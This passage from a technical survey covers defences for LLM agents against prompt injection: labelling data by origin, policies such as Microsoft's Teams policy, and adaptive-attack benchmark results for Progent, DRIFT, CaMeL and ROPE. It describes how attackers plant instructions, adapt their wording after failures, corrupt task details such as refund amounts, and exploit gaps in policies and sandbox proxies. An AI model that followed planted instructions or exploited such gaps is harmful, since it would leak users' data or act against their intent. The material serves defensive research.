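The tool receives the labels of its arguments, so it can compute the result's label from the sources it actually read. The loop in FIDES has to count everything a tool might have read. A label-aware tool can therefore be more precise, but the runtime must trust it to report its sources correctly.

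A server can also send a policy with each tool it offers. The policies in the prototype are short programs in Rego, a language for access rules, and each returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". Microsoft added one function to Rego that looks up the label on any part of the call, and another that uses a read-only tool to fetch facts from the server, such as the current members of a channel. A server that supplies its own policy becomes part of the trusted computing base, since a careless or hostile server could supply a policy that allows everything.

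Few servers provide labels yet. GitHub's server attaches one label to each result if the client asks for it with a special header. For other servers, Microsoft has published the source code of a gateway that adds labels and policies. The gateway supports selected tools in Microsoft's Work IQ servers, which connect agents to mail and Teams. Anyone who adds another server has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft plans to work with the protocol's community on a common proposal.

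### The Teams message policy

Microsoft's sample policy controls messages to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat service. In the example, an agent wants to post that the company will announce a new model on Friday. The call as a whole is untrusted, and only two people may read the text. Suppose they are Alex and Priya. The policy works through these steps:

1. It checks the integrity label on the whole call. If the label is "trusted", the policy allows the message without checking who will read it. Here it is "untrusted", so the policy continues.
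2. It asks the Teams server for the channel's members and removes everyone who may already read the text. If nobody is left, it allows the message. A channel with only Alex and Priya passes.
3. If anyone is left, it asks the user. With Marco in the channel, the prompt warns that sending the message would declassify it to him.
4. If no earlier rule applies, it denies the message.

The sample has a "deny" rule but hardly uses it. The condition for "ask" is that zero or more people are left in step 3, which is always true once the policy has counted them, so every message that gets that far results in "allow" or "ask". A company that wants to forbid some releases outright would need to add a rule, because the sample lets the user approve any of them.

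Step 1 has a more serious weakness, which the FIDES email policy shares. If the runtime hides untrusted data in variables, the whole call can count as trusted even though Sofia supplied the channel name. The policy then allows the message without checking the channel's members.

The policy also checks channel membership only when a message is sent. Someone who joins later may be able to read the message in the channel's history, even if the policy would have required confirmation before sending it to them directly.

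### Copilot CLI and Agent Framework

Microsoft and GitHub have added experimental label support to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Developers turn it on by setting `FIDES_IFC=true`. The agent keeps one label for its whole context, updates it after each tool result and attaches it to the next call. Because that label covers everything the agent has read, this design avoids the gap in step 1 of the Teams policy but still causes label creep.

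The built-in policies cover only selected tools from GitHub's server. As of June 2026, other tool servers had no support, so turning on the flag would not stop an agent from sending the contents of a private repository through a separate mail server.

Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has a security module that checks every tool call against the policy before it runs. After the call, the module hides untrusted content in variables, as FIDES does. The developer decides whether a call that breaks the policy is blocked or sent to a person for approval.

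Microsoft's sample configuration is for an agent that sorts GitHub issues. The agent can read issues, post comments, and read and write files, but only the tool for reading issues is on the list allowed in an untrusted context. Calls that break the policy need approval, so if the agent opens Sofia's issue directly, a person has to approve the reply.

The GitHub features are available in a released product, while Microsoft's were still prototypes or optional modules when it described them in June:

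| Feature | Status | Default | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub integrity filtering | Generally available since October 2026 | `approved` for public repositories, no filter for private ones | GitHub content that the agent fetches through the gateway or command-line proxy |
| GitHub safe outputs | Generally available since October 2026 | Agent job is read-only | Writes the author has configured, but not direct write permissions or custom jobs |
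| GitHub limit on private data in public workflows | In releases since July 2026 | On, with an opt-out | Reads of private repositories from a public one |
| Labels from GitHub's tool server | Prototype, June 2026 | Off until the client sends a header | One label for each result |
| Copilot CLI label checks | Experimental, June 2026 | Off until the user sets a flag | Selected tools from GitHub's server |
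| Agent Framework security module | Included in the Python package, June 2026 | Off until the developer configures it | Every tool call by an agent that uses it |

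## What tests have measured and what the guarantees leave out

The designers of these systems support their security claims with theorems, counts of failed attacks, or both. A count is much stronger evidence if the attacker could adapt to the defence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about a model of the system | No attack that fits the model can break the stated property, even an attack nobody has thought of | Whether the software matches the model, whether the labels and policies are right, and any harm the property doesn't cover |
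| A test against fixed attacks | The software stops these attacks on these tasks | What happens when attackers rewrite a text that failed |
| A test against an attacker who adapts to the defence | An attacker with this knowledge and budget can succeed at least this often | What a more skilful or patient attacker could do |

The two successful attacks on LLMbda's banking agent broke none of its theorems, which guarantee protection for secrets but don't rule out a program endorsing a false payment. *APPA* proves that a call can break a release rule only with an authority's approval, which the log records. The paper acknowledges that this guarantee is weaker than noninterference.

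Most tests of labels and rules have used fixed attacks, often the ones that come with AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues warn that this method has misled researchers before. Adaptive attackers targeted published defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist malicious text, and they broke most of them, although many had stopped nearly every fixed attack.

Systems that enforce rules in ordinary code may resist attacks better. When code compares two sets of readers, an attacker's wording cannot directly change the result. The attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions or corrupt something the comparison depends on, such as a label, a policy or a model that can change either. This is a good reason to expect more resistance, but only tests can show how much a particular system has.

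### Reading a count of zero

Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability *p* and that the trials are independent. The chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since a higher success rate would make a clean record even less likely. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works for large *n* because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. It gives these bounds for two results from earlier sections:

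| Result with no failures | *n* | Upper bound, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| APPA, counting every protected run | 1,320 | 0.23% |
| APPA, counting each task once | 44 | 6.8% |
| Agent libOS, counting every effect | 119 | 2.5% |
| Agent libOS, counting each scripted task once | 33 | 9.1% |

The choice of *n* matters because the trials have to be independent. APPA's runs repeated the same 44 tasks. A model can act differently each time, so repeats add some information, but much less than new tasks would. The uncertainty is therefore between the values in the first two rows.

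The Agent libOS tests don't support even the larger bounds, because the 33 tasks follow scripts and weren't drawn at random from a population of attacks. Running them again would mostly repeat the same result. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), which tests another agent runtime with 18 scripted attacks, describes its cases as "deterministic property tests, not independent samples from an attack population". Such tests are good at finding bugs, but *Agent libOS* likewise states that its figures don't estimate the risk in open-ended use.

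Even with independent trials, the bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, whereas real attackers choose theirs. If one wording in 10,000 always worked, 1,320 random trials would have about an 88% chance of missing it, but an attacker who found it could keep using it. Attackers can also try many times. At a success rate of 0.23% per attempt, a stranger who filed 1,000 issues would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

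A count of zero successful attacks also needs a comparison with an undefended agent. If the attacks fail there too, the test gives no information about the defence. APPA's designers made this comparison, and many of their attacks succeeded without protection. The number of completed tasks also matters, because an agent that does nothing will pass almost any security test.

### An adaptive test of Progent

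Progent, a 2025 system, uses rules to limit which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. It doesn't track where data came from. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can revise them as tool results arrive, while ordinary code checks each call against them. Its designers reported that it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

The model that revises the rules is an obvious target, because it can relax a restriction after reading an attacker's text. Systems that label data try to keep that power away from models. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent by attacking the model that revises its rules, using the default setting, which allows revisions that relax them.

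The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Narisetty and colleagues took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, combined them with every attack goal in that setting, and ran the whole study three times. These are the average shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
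| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did not raise it. The workspace result is not evidence of Progent's effect, because the model ignored the planted text there even without a defence. Excluding workspace, the average success rate would be about 39% with no defence, 6% with Progent, and 4% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

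The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the wording they aimed at the rule-writing model also made the text less persuasive to the agent. They used one hand-written template and didn't revise it after failures. They also didn't try an attack that stays within the actions the rules already permit, which is probably the more serious threat to this kind of defence.

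The small model further limits the result because it may fail to carry out an attack that a more capable model would complete. It also wrote Progent's rules, whereas Progent's designers used GPT-4o for that task. The designers' own adaptive attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 4.2% of the time, so the two studies agree, but neither establishes what a determined attacker could do.

Under the standard attack, Progent reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%. It also required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

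### Attacks that improve with feedback

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the attacker. For each attack goal, a language model writes a text, receives a count of the user tasks that text hijacked, and writes a new one, for six rounds. The attacker isn't told which defence it faces. The main tests covered 389 combinations of user task and attack goal from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings, and used five models, all smaller versions such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

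The ranges below cover the five models. DRIFT is a defence that plans tool calls in advance and uses a model to remove suspicious text.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3–58.6% | 1.8–52.4% | 63.2–89.5% |
| Progent | 0.0–8.2% | 0.5–7.7% | 57.9–78.9% |
| DRIFT | 0.3–3.9% | 1.0–9.0% | 45.6–66.7% |
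| CaMeL | 0.0–1.8% | 0.0–1.8% | 26.3–52.6% |

Adapting the attacks more than doubled their success rate against DRIFT on every model. Ma and colleagues attribute this to DRIFT's reliance on a model's judgement during the run. The success rate against Progent rose on three models and fell slightly on two. The rate against CaMeL, which checks where each argument came from, hardly changed. This is better evidence that origin checks resist reworded attacks than the Progent study provides.

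All the successful attacks on CaMeL were in the travel tasks. Some may have changed only the agent's recommendation, which CaMeL doesn't try to prevent.

The adaptive figures are sometimes lower than the fixed ones because Ma and colleagues required the attacker to produce a new text. A real attacker could reuse the old one, so the higher figure is the better estimate. Ma and colleagues also ran each test only once and caution against reading much into small differences.

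A thorough test would use an attacker who knows the defence and can learn from failures. Narisetty and colleagues' attacker couldn't learn from failures, and Ma and colleagues' attacker didn't know the defence. Researchers can also assume that every injection works, as those who tested ELBA did. The result then depends much less on how well the model resists, though the attacker could still do better by planning around the policy.

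### Tasks that make the agent change its plan

AgentDojo's tasks may make defences look more useful than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub work and daily life with attack goals to make 560 cases. Its tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. In every task, the agent has to adjust its plan to what it finds and follow at least one harmless instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying.

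These results cover GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7–60.0% | 11.9–37.8% |
| Progent | 6.7–25.0% | 0.0–1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0–36.7% | 0.8–3.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads anything, so it could not follow instructions it found later. No attacks succeeded against it, but this is weak evidence of security because it also completed no tasks. Progent struggled to choose the right permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated over a long task until it had blocked nearly everything useful.

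In AgentDyn, Li and colleagues told the agents to finish their tasks without asking the user for confirmation. The results therefore measure what a defended agent can do alone, and an agent that could ask for approval might complete more. AgentDyn is a better test of usefulness than of security because it used a fixed set of attacks, which Li and colleagues describe as relatively weak against the latest models.

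Tracking origins doesn't have to be this restrictive. Ma and colleagues also ran AgentDyn with ROPE, a defence that blocks a call if a sensitive argument comes from untrusted content instead of the user. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE lowered task completion from 46.7% to 43.3% and the success rate of adaptive attacks from 59.1% to 2.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell more, from 36.7% to 25.0%. AutoDojo has six authors, four of whom also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

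### Attacks that change one detail of the task

Most benchmark attacks try to make the agent do something extra. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested attacks that corrupt a detail of the task itself. In one of their 90 cases, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record permits a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99 as the correct amount. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so a rule that permits the refund tool doesn't stop the attack.

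Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with Progent. When two of those models were examined more closely, Progent had blocked only 8 of 116 harmful calls. A bound calculated from Progent's AgentDojo results would have been badly wrong for these attacks.

CaMeL reduced the rate to 1.3%, using policies from Zhang and colleagues that required amounts, recipients and similar arguments to come from trusted fields. But when there was no attack, it completed only 13.3% of the tasks, compared with 95.3% for the undefended agent. This kind of attack would also usefully test the gap in FIDES's email policy.

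### Harms outside the guarantee

The first label on a piece of data can be wrong or missing. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specifies how to assign that label.

APPA's casts handle missing labels fairly well. A cast is trusted code that supplies a label before an action depends on it. *APPA* proves that any check that passes with some labels missing would also pass with every label present, as long as no cast returns a label that is too permissive. False labels are harder to handle. A runtime can take labels from records that outsiders can't edit, such as a repository's member list, and can treat pasted text as untrusted until Alex endorses it. Neither measure helps when a trusted colleague's account has been compromised.

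An attacker can also do harm without any tool call. A false statement in a document may end up in a summary that Alex reads and acts on. APPA addresses this by treating the reply to the user as a sink with its own checks. Its tests included 150 attacks that used poisoned memory, run with a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow planted instructions. APPA let none of them through, while a FIDES configuration with no check between the agent's memory and its replies let through 103.

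That protection reduced task completion. Under the ordinary prompt, APPA completed 71 of 150 memory tasks and the FIDES configuration completed all 150, though strict scoring explains part of the gap. A check on replies also can't solve the problem when Alex asks for a summary of the suspicious document itself. The runtime can then label the statements that came from a stranger, but the label doesn't show whether they are true.

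In some tasks, untrusted content has to determine what the agent does. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves open. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to find a detail such as an amount, and 87.5% when outside text determined the action itself. Progent and DRIFT greatly reduced attack success in the last group, but often because their rules or plans allowed the agent only to read, which also stops it from doing what the user wanted.

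Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. In the refund case, the buyer can describe the damage, but the amount must come from the order record. This is more precise than labeling the buyer's whole message trusted or untrusted, and the agent can use the message without letting the buyer decide everything.

Someone still has to specify which sources may decide which matters. Zhang and colleagues include this in each user's request, but many real requests will omit it. A source can also lie about a matter it is entitled to decide, in which case the agent needs independent evidence. If no suitable source exists, the agent can only ask a person, who may approve without looking closely.

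*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that most defences for general-purpose agents, including CaMeL, DRIFT and Progent, assume that the tools are trustworthy. Tools can also be unsafe in combination. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied a sandbox with no network access and a trusted program outside it that sent approved requests on the agent's behalf. The program checked each request's destination but not its contents, so it delivered a secret to an approved service.

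The reader rule addresses this flaw because it checks the data as well as the destination. Singh and Srinivasa also recommend that testers examine what arrived, since a log of approved and blocked requests can miss a leak. Their study was small and used one model, so its rates mean little, but a single delivered secret is enough to demonstrate the flaw.

Designers can also let the model use only part of a complicated tool. Git, the program developers use to track changes to code, has many options and settings, some of which run other programs. *Agent libOS* offers the model a fixed list of Git operations and refuses to run them if the repository's settings call for unsafe outside helpers. This limits what the model can request but doesn't fix faults in Git itself. Tool servers that the host starts on its own machine still run with the host account's permissions.

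A tool may also report its results incorrectly. APPA can enforce a rule that a message goes out only once, but it relies on the tool to report that the message was sent. *APPA* warns that if the message goes out but the confirmation is lost, the system's record will omit the message, so the rule may allow a second one. The remedy is to give each request an identifier so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat, or to check with the service before trying again.

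Finally, the model can make a mistake without an attack, and labels don't catch it if the model read only trusted data. APPA treats every call the model proposes as untrusted, so the same limits apply to mistakes and attacks. Narrow permissions can reduce the damage, for example by capping the size of a refund. To catch a wrong choice within those limits, the runtime must compare the call with the user's request, as in IntentFlow.
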